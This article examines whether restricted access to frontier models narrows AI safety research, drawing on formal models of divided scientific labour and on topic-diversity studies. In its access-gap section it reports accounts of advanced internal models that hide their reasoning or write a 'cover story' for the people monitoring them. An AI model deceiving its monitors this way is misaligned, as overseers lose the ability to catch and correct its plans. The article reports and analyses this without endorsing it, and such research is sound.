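# Narrowing of AI safety research under concentrated model access

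## What the claim of narrowing says

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It covers what models can do, what they tend to do unprompted, and how people can notice and correct either. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that train the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of their best models private, and they employ many of the people who study how to make such models safe.

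Critics hold that concentrated model access narrows AI safety research. They say researchers everywhere drift towards the labs' questions and methods, while unorthodox or hostile work dwindles. They call the extreme case a "monoculture". The complaint combines several claims, some much easier to check than others.

### Who does the research, and what they work on

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, counts only technical work meant to stop future systems from having large unintended bad effects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also counts studies of products already on the market, such as work on bias or on errors in medical use. The narrower definition excludes some of the work that critics say has declined.

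Safety staff at the labs work in teams with names like Alignment, Interpretability and Preparedness. The biggest group works on post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Arb Research estimates that this group has over 500 full-time posts across the industry, "in some sense". Universities offer more freedom but far less money. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and METR (which specialises in testing frontier models) try to combine academic freedom with a company's pace. A small group of donors pays for much of this work. The best known, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024, according to Transformer,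 which has Coefficient as its main funder. Governments have also entered the field, with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People move between all of these organisations. For example, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs.

A research agenda, as the word is used here, is a set of papers and people sharing a problem, a method and an account of how the work would reduce risk. The main ones are these:

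- Post-training alignment adjusts a model's behaviour with feedback until it acts as its developer intends.
- Scalable oversight looks for ways in which weaker judges, human or machine, can supervise systems stronger than themselves.
- AI control assumes that a model may be working against its operators and designs procedures for getting useful work out of it anyway.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to catch bad plans early.
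- Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, in recent years often with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features.
- Probing and steering use simpler tools on the same internal activity, either to detect a property such as dishonesty or to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.
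- Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- Scheming evaluations test whether a model hides its aims or abilities from the people overseeing it.
- Guaranteed-safe AI seeks mathematical assurance that a system's outputs meet a formal specification.
- Agent foundations works on the underlying theory of goals, agency and optimisation.
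- Multi-agent safety studies what happens when many AI systems deal with one another.
- Deployment-stage research studies the effects of AI systems in actual use.

A research agenda is heterodox if it lies outside the main programmes of the frontier labs. Heterodox agendas include technical long shots, such as agent foundations, and critical work, such as research on harms a company's product does to its users.

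### Levels of access

Many of these agendas require more access than a chat interface provides. The table shows what a researcher can do at each level of access and gives one question that can first be answered at that level.

| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Will the model give dangerous instructions if a user disguises the request? |
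| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Did safety training remove a dangerous skill, or only hide it? |
| White-box | Read and change weights and internal activations | When the model states a falsehood, does something inside it mark the statement as false? |
| Training checkpoints and data | Compare versions saved during training and search the examples | When did the model start cheating on tests, and what taught it to? |
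| Usage logs | Study records of real conversations and incidents | How often does the model flatter users into bad decisions? |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box testers can try only a small fraction of possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on their skill at prompting. A refusal is also ambiguous, since the model may lack the knowledge or may be declining to share it. Fine-tuning helps to distinguish the two cases. If a little extra training brings the knowledge out, the model probably already had it. White-box access goes further by letting researchers alter an internal activation and see whether the behaviour changes, so they can test an explanation that would remain a guess if they had only the outputs.

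The levels can't be ranked in a single order from least to most access. A model with open weights (parameters that anyone can download, run, inspect and modify) gives full white-box access, but it usually comes without its training data and never with the usage logs. A business that builds on a lab's model has logs of its own customers but no weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls the business's position "grey-box", but Charnock and colleagues use that word for a partial view of the internals together with ordinary fine-tuning, so the term is best avoided.

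Access to older versions of models also matters. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that researchers need whole families of models to study how behaviour changes with scale, and that developers often withdraw the old ones. Outside evaluators need enough time, too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

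### The access gap in late 2026

Outsiders normally have black-box access to the leading closed models through a paid interface, and deeper access depends on the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to model internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited". Usage data is, if anything, harder to get. Strauss and colleagues say that only the companies hold interaction logs, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results, and that academic partnerships typically require the company's approval before publication.

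Access to fine-tuning for closed models is shrinking too. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new organisations. It cut off inactive customers in July and will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. It is also due to shut down GPT-5 and o3, two models from 2025, on 11 December 2026.

Companies can restrict what researchers do with a model as well as what they see of it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards quietly weakened the model's answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests from researchers, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, the company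 apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, but did not say it would remove it. The restriction targeted work on building models rather than on studying their safety, and Goldman names no safety project that it stopped. The case does show that a lab can degrade a research tool without its users knowing.

Open-weight models fill part of the gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its capability index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies with the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions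 developers cannot see. Even with a lag of eight to ten months, outsiders have strong models whose internals they can study. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025), who runs FAR.AI, one of the nonprofits in question, called open-weight models a "big benefit" for independent researchers.

Those estimates compare open-weight models only with closed models that outsiders can test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some of the sources also described advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write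 a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If they are right, chain-of-thought monitoring is needed to catch behaviour that already occurs in models most of the field cannot query, let alone inspect internally.

Some lab employees told Transformer that they have little more model access than academics do.

### Four claims in one

The critics' case has four parts:

1. Convergence: a growing share of safety researchers works on the same few agendas.
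2. Direction: those agendas are the ones that frontier labs favour.
3. Cause: unequal access to models brought the shift about.
4. Loss: worthwhile alternatives have had too little work as a result.

"Narrowing" in the strict sense requires the fourth, which can fail even when any of the first three holds. Convergence by itself is only a fact about where people work.

Critics stress different parts of the claim. Transformer focuses on convergence and direction. It describes a field in which "research coalesces around a few small clusters", and quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who blames the surge of mechanistic interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leadership and of allied grantmakers. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, focuses on the cause, arguing that a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier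 and "which research paths are permissible". Strauss and colleagues argue that business incentives steer the labs' own research away from harms in deployed products. Some experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also worry about commercial influence, though the study stresses the value of the companies' data and staff.

Model access is only one proposed cause of the narrowing. Others include salaries, a small set of funders, friendships in a few cities and the labs' commercial interests. Transformer's article attributes the narrowing mostly to funding and social ties, so a reader could accept everything in it and still doubt that opening up the models would change what people study. Access could also matter indirectly. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, suggests in the article that work done without model access feels less relevant to some researchers.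 That feeling could lead them to switch topics even where an open-weight model would have been sufficient.

### The case against

A field may also converge because it has learned something. If one method catches deceptive models and its rivals do not, researchers should switch to it, and the decline in work on the rivals is progress. Following the labs can also be practical, because a safety technique reduces risk only if the people who train models use it. Gleave urged researchers to develop methods so good that every developer would want them. On that view, overlap between what labs favour and what outsiders study is partly the goal. Labs also have a security reason to restrict access, beyond any wish to keep critics out. Access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer or steal a model, a risk that Charnock and colleagues take seriously even though they think safeguards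 can probably contain it.

The field may also be more varied than it looks. The review by Arb Research lists several dozen agendas, from debate between models to theories of human social instincts, although a two-person project and a programme with hundreds of staff each get one entry. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, suggests that the field is more split on important questions than outsiders may infer. The charge of monoculture is not new. In *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, an older forum thread, a safety researcher rejected it when the supposed orthodoxy came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early nonprofit, rather than from companies with private models. Access to models therefore cannot be the whole explanation for why the field looks uniform to some people.

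A loss of variety would matter even if the popular agendas are good ones, mostly because nobody yet knows which of them will work on much stronger systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes a common view that risk assessments find more when they include independent review and several disciplines. That is a reason to want variety, but it doesn't show how much is enough.

### What the evidence can show

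Theory can identify when convergence becomes wasteful, but not whether it has happened. Publication counts can show convergence and direction, but they omit unpublished work and reveal little about motive. Surveys of the field can find heterodox agendas and show how many people work on them. A case study can trace one method from lab to university and establish who adopted it first, but it covers only one case. Controlled experiments that compare a favoured method with a simple alternative provide evidence about loss, and about the defence that the field just followed what worked. Career data can show whether hiring and mentoring steer newcomers, which would be an alternative explanation to access. Testimony can cover what the other sources miss, such as projects nobody started, but the people who speak up are rarely typical. The most direct evidence for the causal claim comes from changes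 in access. If a lab closes an interface or a strong open-weight model appears, and topics shift soon afterwards while little else has changed, access probably contributed to the shift.

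## Theoretical models of when a research field narrows too far

Philosophers of science have long asked whether a research community can agree too much. Since 1990, they have studied this question with simple mathematical models in which researchers choose between rival methods. The early models help distinguish a field that has learned something from one that has dropped alternatives too soon, although they don't include AI or technology companies.

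### Dividing researchers between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses the example of phlogiston theory, the eighteenth-century account of burning that Lavoisier's chemistry replaced. He imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49 one morning in 1787, and that an experiment at noon reversed those figures. If every chemist followed the evidence, the whole profession would change sides within days. Each chemist's choice would be sensible, but the community would always be committed entirely to one theory when the evidence barely favoured it over the other. Kitcher would prefer a minority to persist with the less supported theory, as Alexander du Toit did when he kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysical arguments seemed to rule it out.

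Kitcher's formal model concerns chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and can either use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. They all agree that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so they all use it, and in the story they still haven't solved the problem. Kitcher describes each method by a "return function", the chance that it succeeds if n people work on it. One version is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. With this function, each additional person adds less than the one before.

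In an invented example, a field has 100 researchers, with n working on method A and the other m on method B. A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) and B with probability 0.4(1 − e^(−m/20)). With everyone on A, the chance of success is 0.6(1 − e^(−5)), or about 0.596. With 60 people on A and 40 on B, the separate chances are 0.570 and 0.346. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.570)(1 − 0.346), or about 0.719. Moving 40 people to the method everyone agrees is worse raises the field's chance of success by 12 percentage points, because those 40 were adding less than 3 points to A's chance.

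The best split is 58 to 42, but the exact figure matters little. Ten people on B raise the chance of success to 0.657, which is half of the possible gain, and twenty raise it to 0.693. A field can therefore be healthy with one dominant agenda, and most of the damage comes when almost nobody works on the alternatives. The gain also depends on B having a reasonable chance of success. If B's ceiling were 0.05 instead of 0.4, the best split would still give it 16 or 17 people, but the chance of success would rise only from 0.596 to 0.602.

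Kitcher also considers methods that achieve very little until a critical mass of people work on them. If one such method can absorb the whole workforce before its returns level off, everyone should work on whichever method is better. So a small field with expensive methods may have good reason to concentrate.

The calculation so far assumes that A and B fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that a shared obstacle defeats both methods with probability s, however many people work on them, while each method's overall chance of success stays the same. Each method can then succeed only when the obstacle is absent, so the two succeed together more often. The chance that at least one works becomes p_A + p_B − p_A p_B/(1 − s), where p_A and p_B are the separate chances.

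| Chance of a shared obstacle (s) | All 100 on A | 60 on A, 40 on B | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.596 | 0.719 | 0.123 |
| 0.2 | 0.596 | 0.670 | 0.074 |
| 0.3 | 0.596 | 0.634 | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 0.596 | 0.587 | −0.009 |

At 0.4, the shared obstacle causes every failure of A that more staff could not prevent. B would fail in those cases too, so the people working on it would do more good on A.

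Safety research could cover twice as many topics and gain little protection if all of them depended on the same assumption. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders, for example, are different tools, but both read a model's internal activity. If a future model's plans leave no readable trace there, both will fail. An AI control procedure that doesn't rely on that activity would be more likely to keep working.

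Kitcher's example fits AI safety poorly in two ways. He assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, but a safety technique may pass every test on today's models and fail on stronger ones. He also maximises the chance that at least one method succeeds, which is the wrong goal if developers want several safeguards working at once. Both differences tend to strengthen the case for variety.

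### Prizes, pay and access

Kitcher's high-minded chemists do not spread out by themselves. Each asks only which method is better, so they all choose A. He then imagines chemists who want a prize. Everyone working on a successful method has an equal chance of winning, so each researcher's chance falls as more people join the method. Suppose each successful method in the example carries one prize. The first researcher to leave A for B would more than triple their chance of winning, from about 0.006 to 0.020. Others would follow until the split reached 63 to 37, when nobody would gain by moving. The community's chance of success would then be 0.718, close to the highest it can achieve.

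Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies similar reasoning to the custom of giving credit to whoever discovers something first and little to anyone else, however close they came. He explains the custom as a way to spread effort across research programmes to society's benefit. The custom makes most sense where a second discovery of the same thing adds little.

That condition is doubtful in safety research, where a company's finding about its own model may be worth much more once an outsider has repeated it. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, and that Kitcher and Strevens's defence of it assumes that published findings hold up. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, weakened the assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models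 in simulations and found that the results no longer held and, under some conditions, reversed.

Even if the models are right, self-interest spreads people out only when the prizes are comparable. If the prize for success on A were twice the prize for success on B, the prize-seekers in the example would split 85 to 15 between A and B, and the chance of success would fall to 0.68. If it were more than about 3.3 times as large, nobody would work on B. Frontier labs award only some of the prizes in AI safety, but they offer high salaries and a good deal of prestige, so work that appeals to them may be better rewarded.

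Unequal access can leave B with no researchers even when the prizes are equal. Suppose the people on B lack the model access they need and progress at a fifth of the speed, so that 40 of them achieve what eight did before. Every prize-seeker now chooses A, and the chance of success is again 0.596. The best split with unequal access, about 62 to 38, would give 0.627, compared with 0.719 for the best split with equal access. About three quarters of the loss therefore comes from B's researchers being slowed down, and a quarter from researchers abandoning B.

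Either a pay gap or an access gap, if large enough, leaves all 100 researchers on A, so an observer cannot tell which gap caused this by counting who works on what.

A field can also get stuck when a method needs a critical mass of researchers, because anyone who switches to it alone achieves nothing and so has no reason to switch. Kitcher's remedy is an autocratic laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. A nonprofit with a dozen staff, or a grantmaker willing to fund a full team, could do the same for a neglected safety agenda.

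### Agreeing too early

In Kitcher's model, researchers know from the start how promising each method is, but real researchers have to find out, and they can be unlucky. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists test it, while the two sceptics stay with the old treatment, which everyone understands so well that using it teaches them nothing new. Both tests happen to come out slightly against the new treatment. Once all four have heard both results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below 0.5, so nobody tests the new treatment again or discovers the mistake. The chance of two such unlucky results is 16%.

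If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other's result, their estimate would have stayed at about 0.56, and they would have run another test. Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Groups in which each member saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better treatment most often. Groups in which everyone saw every result did so least often, though they reached it much faster.

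Zollman also tried a ring of researchers with one member at the hub whose results everyone could see, like a frontier lab whose papers the whole field reads. This group did worse than the plain ring but better than the group in which everyone saw everything. Across all possible networks of six people, the number of connections predicted failure, but how unequally they were distributed did not. The prominence of a few labs is therefore not enough to explain a premature consensus in Zollman's model. However, any researcher in his model can test the new treatment, whereas outsiders often cannot repeat a lab's experiment on a closed AI model, which makes an early mistake harder to correct.

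Zollman's 2010 follow-up examined a real case, research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species badly. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers for over two decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it and eventually won a Nobel Prize. In Zollman's simulations, stubborn researchers protected a group from this kind of error about as well as limited communication did. However, groups that were both stubborn and poorly informed failed to agree. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for each option to be properly tested and then ends.

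Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations over a much wider range of settings and found that the benefit of limited communication was fragile. Zollman had compared treatments with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. In groups of ten with 1,000 trials per person per round, the sparse network's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better rate was 0.51, and vanished at 0.525. In groups of 100 with the original rates, the fully connected network was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected network.

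Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that communication structure matters only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, batches of data are small and the options are nearly equal in quality. Parts of AI safety may fit that description, since it is hard to say which of two methods would work better on a system that does not exist yet. Even so, they see better remedies than limiting communication between researchers, such as raising standards of evidence or having some people keep exploring the option that looks worse. Transient diversity was still needed in all the models they discuss.

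Convergence is healthy if the alternatives received enough work to show what they could do and the evidence favoured the approach that won. It is harmful if researchers left the alternatives before that point, or if something other than evidence keeps them from going back. Both end with most researchers doing the same thing, so the field's current state cannot distinguish them, but the order of events can help. For example, it matters whether researchers compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools before or after many of them adopted sparse autoencoders.

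Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that mechanisms which preserve alternative theories can also delay agreement on one that works. That delay could do harm if a safety technique is ready and models are already in use.

### Industrial selection

None of the researchers in these models has a sponsor. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) adds one, drawing on a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the second approach and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators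 should assess the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

The quick measure became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply increased deaths. By one estimate that Holman and Bruner cite, they had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. Morganroth had held the same views before the companies funded him. The companies could pick researchers whose methods already suited them and help them publish more, so nobody needed to bribe him or change his mind.

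This can happen when researchers start out with different methods, the field rewards productivity, and industry can choose whom to support. Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 honest researchers who compare a useless drug, with a success rate of 0.45, to no treatment, with a rate of 0.5. Each researcher's method distorts the results a little, in one direction or the other. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement learns the method of an existing member, most probably a productive one. Industry pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough. Even modest funding made the community noticeably less likely to reach the right answer, and more funding reduced its chances further. Funding had no such effect when all the researchers started with the same method.

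An independent funder could make the problem worse. When a simulated public agency supported the most productive researchers, most of its money went to people whom industry had already made productive. The agency helped only if it ignored industry-funded trials when judging applicants. A safety grantmaker that ranks people by their publications could make the same mistake if some of those publications came from privileged access to a lab's models.

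Much of the mechanism also applies to AI safety. The field contains many methods, and established researchers train newcomers, partly through fellowships with mentors at the labs. Labs choose whom to hire and can choose who gets deeper access, which, like money, lets a researcher run more experiments. Test scores on current models are the counterpart to the heartbeat measure, because they are quick to collect, while the behaviour of later, stronger models in real use takes years to observe.

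Other parts of the comparison fit less well. A drug company profits if researchers conclude that its drug works. A frontier lab likewise gains if people believe its models are safe, but it also stands to lose a great deal if it wrongly believes this itself, so it has some reason to support work that could embarrass it. The simulated researchers also work on a single question with a fixed answer, whereas safety researchers choose among questions. Labs could therefore shift the field towards some topics and away from others without making any published finding false. That would support the critics' claim about direction, but leave open whether the neglected topics deserved more work. Lastly, a large trial eventually exposed the problem with the heart drugs, but no equivalent trial is possible on AI systems that nobody has built.

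### Shared tools, and the limits of models

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) bring AI into this literature in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. They describe a research project as a series of yes-or-no decisions, where the value of one decision may depend on several others. When many decisions interact, a team can easily get stuck with a strategy that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists. In each round of the simulation, a team may copy its most successful neighbour, try a change within its own expertise, or ask an AI system about the decisions that AI can handle.

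An AI system that gave everyone the same advice helped only in narrow circumstances, mainly when its part of the problem was separable from the rest and teams relied on it in moderation. Otherwise, the community quickly settled on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Having the system pick at random among several good answers helped only with separable problems. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped much more widely.

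Fazelpour and colleagues model reliance on AI tools. Their simulation leaves out closed weights and employment by the companies that make the tools, so it is not evidence that labs narrow the field by restricting access or hiring people. It would be relevant to safety research if researchers in different organisations let the same few assistants influence their choice of methods.

Rosenstock and colleagues describe these models as "how-potentially" stories, which identify something that might happen in a real community and deserves investigation, and they give more weight to results that hold when a model's settings change. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* takes a stricter view. It argues that such models can provide evidence about real science only after they have passed robustness tests, and that calling them mere possibility stories does not make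 them more informative. By either standard, the models make it credible that honest and sensible people can divide a field's work badly, and that money or access can be the reason. They cannot show that this has happened in AI safety, where nobody knows how much any agenda could achieve at most or how likely two agendas are to fail together.

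## Measures of topic diversity in AI research as a whole

In the theoretical models, everyone can see how many researchers work on each method, but in a real field, researchers have to sort publications into topics and then measure how evenly the papers are spread across them. Several groups have done this for AI research as a whole. Safety research is a small part of that literature, but anyone claiming that it has narrowed needs the same tools and faces the same problems.

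### Counting topics

The usual measure of topic diversity is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is a topic's share of the papers and the sum runs over all topics. Entropy is zero when every paper is on one topic and highest when all topics have equal shares. Entropy is hard to interpret by itself, so it helps to convert it into e^H, the effective number of topics, which is the number of equally sized topics that would have the same entropy.

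In a field with four topics, each with a quarter of the papers, the Shannon entropy H is ln 4, or 1.386, and the effective number of topics, e^H, is 4. If one topic grows to 70% of the papers and the others shrink to 10% each, H falls to 0.940 and the effective number to 2.6. All four topics still exist, but the field is only as varied as one with two or three topics of equal size.

The conversion also avoids confusion about units. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives an entropy of about 2.0 for the mix of disciplines in the citations of computer vision and machine learning, and about 1.4 for web and information retrieval. Those values correspond to 7.4 and 4.1 equally common disciplines if the entropy was calculated with natural logarithms, but to 4 and 2.6 if it was calculated with base-2 logarithms. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice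 Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), a study of education research grants, points out that entropy measures breadth, not quality.

A small group of papers tends to look narrow simply because it is small. If researchers choose at random among 100 equally popular topics, 20 papers will cover about 18 of them, while 1,000 papers will cover practically all 100. The standard remedy is rarefaction, which means drawing many random samples from the larger group, each the size of the smaller group, and averaging their diversity. Comparisons of companies with universities need this correction because universities publish far more papers.

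The choice of topic list can even reverse a trend in measured diversity. Suppose language models account for 40% of a field's papers in one year and 70% a few years later, while three other topics share the rest equally. Measured diversity falls if an analyst treats language models as a single topic, but rises if the analyst divides them into subtopics that each make up 10% of the field's papers, which gives four subtopics at first and seven later.

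| Topic list | Effective topics, earlier year | Effective topics, later year |
|---|---|---|
| Language models as one topic | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Language models as several subtopics | 6.6 | 10.0 |

The first analyst can correctly report that the field is narrowing, and the second that it is becoming more varied. Real counts are just as sensitive to how topics are defined. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts papers at five leading AI conferences. For 2025, it reports 595 papers on reinforcement learning under that exact label, but 1,202 when related topics such as deep and multi-agent reinforcement learning are included.

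### Companies and universities up to 2020

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos began the current debate with *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). They were concerned that deep learning, which large technology companies had done much to develop, might crowd out other approaches before anyone fully understood its drawbacks. They downloaded 1.84 million preprints posted to arXiv up to August 2020 and identified roughly 100,000 on AI. Their topic model grouped words that tend to appear in the same abstracts into 750 topics, of which they discarded 193 as too common or too vague to be informative.

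They then calculated diversity in three ways, with three variants of each. "Balance" depends only on how evenly papers are spread across topics, and one variant is Shannon entropy. The Rao-Stirling index also depends on how different the topics are, so a field split between two kinds of image classifier scores lower than one split between image classifiers and formal logic. Weitzman's measure adds up the differences between topics regardless of topic size, so a topic with three papers counts as much as one with 3,000.

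Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012, then levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure followed a smoother path and levelled off earlier in most variants. In a January 2022 revision of the study, Klinger and colleagues added tests with a different definition of AI, a different topic model and equal numbers of papers from each year. They generally found the same rise and plateau, with a decline in some cases.

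The paper's main result is that AI research stopped becoming more varied while it grew very quickly. The evidence that variety fell is weaker. The paper says that diversity has "perhaps" started to decline, but the summary of it in the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* leaves out the "perhaps". The OECD essay does acknowledge that concentration might make research more efficient by keeping researchers out of dead ends.

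Klinger and colleagues compared companies with everyone else by drawing samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015 from each group, 30 times for each measure. Papers with at least one company author were less diverse on all nine variants. They focused relatively more on language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware that deep learning needs, while universities did relatively more on medical scans, epidemics, and law and ethics. Companies also specialised in adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model), a topic close to safety.

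The gap is much less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations that had each published at least 75 AI papers, adjusting for how much they published. Companies were narrower in 15 of 18 regressions, but the difference was statistically significant (a t-value beyond 1.96) in only five. Nine of the regressions also included a separate term for each organisation. Because an organisation's status as a company is fixed in the data, those nine cannot cleanly separate the effect of being a company from the effect of being a particular organisation, such as Google. The difference was significant in two of the other nine.

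After adjustment, a few prolific institutions were among the narrowest, although the margins of error were wide. Most were universities, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, but the group also included Google and Microsoft. The same four universities were among companies' most frequent co-authors. The 15 most active companies took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, but their share fell to almost a fifth in early 2020 because others were publishing more.

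A group that works on few topics does not necessarily make the whole field narrower. Suppose universities write 80% of the papers, spread equally over ten topics, and companies write the other 20% on only two. If the companies' topics are among the universities' ten, the field has 9.3 effective topics, slightly fewer than the universities alone. If the companies work on two new topics, the field has 12. To narrow the field much, companies would have to publish a larger share of its papers or lead other researchers to work on the same topics.

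Klinger and colleagues looked for signs that companies influence what other researchers study. Papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for the rest, and still received about twice as many after adjustment for year, team size and topic. This shows that other researchers notice company work, but they can cite a paper without changing what they study. Klinger and colleagues call their study descriptive and suggest following researchers who cite companies, work with them or move to them.

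### When companies and universities write together

Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, looked more closely at collaboration, using data from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their software. The data covered three popular fields (computer vision, language processing and classifiers) and one in decline, expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge as rules. About 79.5% of the papers came from purely academic teams (a category that includes nonprofits and government bodies), 15.5% from mixed teams and 5.1% from companies alone.

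Houssard used rarefaction with 1,000 draws and found higher entropy in academic work than in industrial work in all four fields. Papers with a company author also tended to combine topics in more conventional ways. Mixed teams resembled companies in their topics, and they were slower and less likely than academic teams to publish formally. Houssard concludes that any convergence between universities and companies happens through these teams. The great majority of papers were still purely academic, and these kept a distinct profile.

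Houssard suggests that adding a company author pulls a project towards the company's interests. The data fit equally well with the explanation that academics who already work on those subjects are the ones who find company partners. The drug companies in Holman and Bruner's example likewise chose researchers whose methods already suited them. Telling the two explanations apart would require following the same academics before and after their first joint project. Testing whether model access played a part would also require a record of who had access to which models.

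In the same sample, the ranking by variety of programming languages differs from the ranking by variety of topics. Academic projects were the least varied in their languages, and 41% used only Python, compared with 36% of industrial projects.

Unlike Houssard, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that mixed papers did not differ significantly in content from others. They examined 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023, of which 1,919 were mixed. The companies in their sample differed from those at the centre of the safety debate, with Microsoft's Asian laboratory and Alibaba leading the list. The two studies used different corpora and different tests of content, so neither refutes the other, but the evidence that a company partner changes what academics study is thin.

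Even the size of the mixed group depends on the source. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an earlier count by Färber and Tampakis of about 72,000 academic papers, 3,800 mixed and 1,500 from companies. Mixed papers are 5% of that total, a third of Houssard's share. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that academics and company researchers write AI preprints together far less often than they would if authors teamed up at random, and that the growth in output has brought little extra mixing. If convergence happens mainly through mixed teams, most academic work is not part of it.

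### Trends up to 2025

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between papers by their vocabulary, without using a list of topics. The distance between two papers ranges from 0 for identical use of terms to 1 for no overlap, and is averaged over 100,000 random pairs for each year and discipline. Between 2015 and 2025, the average distance fell almost linearly in computer science, by 0.016 in total, but hardly changed in mathematics and physics.

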